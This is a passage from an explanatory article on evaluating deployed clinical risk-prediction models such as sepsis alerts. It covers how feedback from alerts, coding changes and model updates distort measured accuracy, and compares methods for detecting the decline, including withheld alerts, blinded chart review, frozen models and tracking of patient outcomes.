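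Model updates complicate the comparison because a score of 30% may mean something different after each update, and because earlier patients' outcomes help determine later patients' scores. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by calculating the scores each patient would have received from other versions of the model and threshold, then comparing patients whose full sets of scores are similar. A hospital using this method would have to be able to run every old version.

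In one simulation, a clinic referred patients to a heart disease prevention programme if their risk was above a threshold. The clinic kept adjusting the threshold to refer 30% of patients, raising it from 10% to about 18%. The method estimated that referral increased attendance by 24.0 percentage points at the final threshold, close to the true figure of 24.7.

This measures the effect of the intervention near the threshold, not the accuracy of the model. A team could use it to estimate the share of events that alerts prevent, but would have to assume that the share is the same for patients at much higher risk. The recorded outcome also has to be reliable. If an alert makes clinicians more likely to enter a sepsis code, the rate of sepsis codes will jump at the threshold even if patients' health doesn't change.

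### Using both groups in a trial

The control group in a randomised trial gives an unbiased estimate of how well a model predicts events without treatment. But trials are expensive, and this estimate uses no data from the treatment group. Chen and colleagues looked for a way to use data from both groups.

A simple average of the two groups' AUROCs can favour the wrong model. Suppose treatment prevents most events among the highest-risk patients. A good model ranks those patients highest, but few of them now have events, so its measured AUROC drops. A worse model that ranks them lower is penalised less and may appear better.

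Their method, nuisance parameter weighting, first uses the control group to estimate each treated patient's risk without treatment. A patient with an estimated risk of 30% counts as 0.3 of a case and 0.7 of a non-case, regardless of the recorded outcome. This gives one AUROC for the treated group. A second AUROC uses the treated patients' recorded outcomes, corrected for how much treatment probably changed each patient's risk. The method averages the two, then combines the average with the control group's own AUROC, weighting each by group size.

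The researchers tested the method on random samples of 200 simulated patients, and on real records of urinary infections where laboratory tests had shown which antibiotics would have worked. In the version published at the AAAI conference in March 2026, Chen and colleagues report that the method led to better model choices than using the control group alone, across a range of treatment effects and sample sizes.

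The method is unbiased only if its estimates of risk and treatment effect are unbiased. That could be a problem for a hospital that withholds just 10% of its alerts, because it would have to make those estimates from a very small control group. A candidate model might also look better than it is if it makes the same mistakes as the model that estimates the untreated risk.

### Testing for feedback

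Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, ask a simpler question: do predictions affect outcomes at all? They propose assigning predictions to people at random, before anyone has trained a model, and testing whether the outcomes differ. If a₀ and a₁ are the event rates with the two predictions, the number of people needed in each group is about

N = 3.84 × [2(a₀ + a₁) − (a₀ + a₁)²] / [2(a₀ − a₁)²]

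With this many people, the expected result only just reaches significance at the 5% level, so the test would miss the effect about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take roughly twice as many people.

| Event rates in the two groups | N per group | For an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 40% and 10% | 16 | About 33 |
| 74% and 47% | 25 | About 51 |
| 40% and 36% | 1,131 | About 2,300 |

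The last row applies to a hospital whose alerts prevent 10% of events, as in the setting closest to CHARTwatch, the deterioration model in Toronto. Gower-Winter and Krempl use "regions of indistinguishability" for effects too small to detect with the number of people available.

Assigning predictions at random would be hard to justify on a ward, because staff would get false warnings about healthy patients and no warning about some sick ones. Withholding real alerts answers much of the same question with less risk. The paper's only real-world test used a fashion website, where the random "prediction" was an item's position on the page and the outcome was whether a visitor clicked on it. The effect among visitors to the men's section was so small that the test detected it in only 52% of samples of 100,000.

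The method also assumes that labels are reliable and available immediately. It detects a difference in recorded outcomes, so it can't distinguish an alert that prevents sepsis from one that changes how staff record it.

### Reviewing charts of unflagged patients

The hospital needs clinicians to read charts to find out which recorded diagnoses are real. Reading only the charts of flagged patients would show how many alerts were false but not how many cases the model missed. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues compare this with verification bias, a long-known problem in evaluating diagnostic tests. If only patients who test positive get a biopsy, nobody discovers the disease in those who test negative.

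Suppose reviewers at the invented hospital read 100 charts of flagged patients with a sepsis code. In the example where half the false alarms lead to a code, about 36 of those patients will not have sepsis. The reviewers also read 400 randomly chosen charts of unflagged patients and find ten cases of sepsis. That suggests about 200 missed cases among all 8,300 unflagged patients, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 100 to 380. With 800 cases correctly flagged, sensitivity could be anywhere from 68% to 89%.

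The team can narrow this range by reviewing more charts of patients just below the threshold, where missed cases are more common, and adjusting for the oversampling. Repeating the review every year would also show whether coding habits are changing.

Reviewers shouldn't know which patients triggered alerts, since that could influence their judgement. The alert and the score are easy to remove from the chart, but traces of a doctor's response, such as a note saying "possible sepsis", are harder to remove. Reviewers could first judge the vital signs and test results without the notes, then look at the full chart. They may also class a successful alert as a false alarm.

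### Keeping the original model running

A hospital can also run a frozen copy of its original model on current patients without showing the output to clinicians. Comparing its alerts with the updated model's makes gradual changes easier to see. If every quarterly update changes 3% of alerts, up to 24% could differ from the original's after two years.

As in the comparison before a release, the team can review the charts of patients about whom the two models disagree. The frozen model may be wrong, particularly if treatments have improved. If an earlier model altered the latest recorded labels, the team can't use them to tell which model is right and needs withheld alerts or chart review instead. Somebody also has to keep the frozen model's inputs working when the record system changes.

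### Tracking patients' health separately

van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend looking at decisions and patients' outcomes as well as predictive accuracy. For a sepsis model, a hospital might track deaths within 30 days, transfers to intensive care and days on antibiotics. It should calculate these for all admissions rather than only for patients with a sepsis code, so that changes in coding don't distort them.

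A hospital that tracks patient outcomes can detect harm that it would miss by tracking accuracy alone. In the example of alternating scores, it would see events among the high-risk patients rise from 100 to 400 when the second model goes live. In the example of false alarms that become diagnoses, antibiotic use would probably rise even if deaths didn't.

Changes in health are hard to attribute to the model, though, because a bad flu season can raise deaths and a new drug can reduce them. *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* describes two studies of the same validated model of postoperative nausea with very different conclusions. One was a randomised trial of a tool that assisted anaesthetists, and the other compared periods before and after the introduction of a tool that gave them instructions. The same predictions may help patients in one form and not in another, but the difference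 in study design could also explain some of the disagreement.

A withheld-alert group offers a fairer comparison, but it may be far too small for rare outcomes. If 12% of flagged patients died without an alert and 10% with one, the hospital would need roughly 2,300 withheld alerts for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 170 a year, that would take more than 13 years. Several hospitals could pool their results if they used the same model.

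### Which methods catch which causes

In the table below, "misreads" means that a method responds to the problem but its result suggests the wrong explanation. The chart on recorded labels compares predicted with recorded cases. The chart on untreated patients assumes that enough flagged patients go untreated and that one of Feng and colleagues' two conditions holds. Its entry for false alarms also assumes that every patient with a mistaken diagnosis got treatment and is therefore not in the chart. Both charts start a new baseline with each version of the model. Patient outcomes here include antibiotic use.

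| Cause of decline | Chart on recorded labels | Chart on untreated patients | Withheld alerts | Blinded chart review | Frozen model | Patient outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The label has always missed many cases | Misses | Misses | Misses | Detects | Misses | Misses |
| The same features now imply a different risk | Detects | Detects | Detects slowly | Detects slowly | Misreads if the team trusts the old model | Misreads |
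| Coders start to label milder cases | Misreads as higher risk | Misreads as higher risk | Misses | Detects | Detects after a refit | Detects after a refit, if antibiotic use rises |
| Treatment hides risk | Misreads as decay | Detects after a refit | Detects | Misreads as false alarms | Detects after a refit | Detects after a refit |
| False alarms become labels | Misreads as higher risk | Detects after a refit | Detects | Detects | Detects after a refit | Detects if antibiotic use rises |
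| Each update is slightly worse | Misses | Misses | Detects slowly | Detects slowly | Detects, with reliable labels | Misses |
| The team reuses its test set | Misses | Misses | Detects slowly | Detects slowly | Detects, with reliable labels | Misses |
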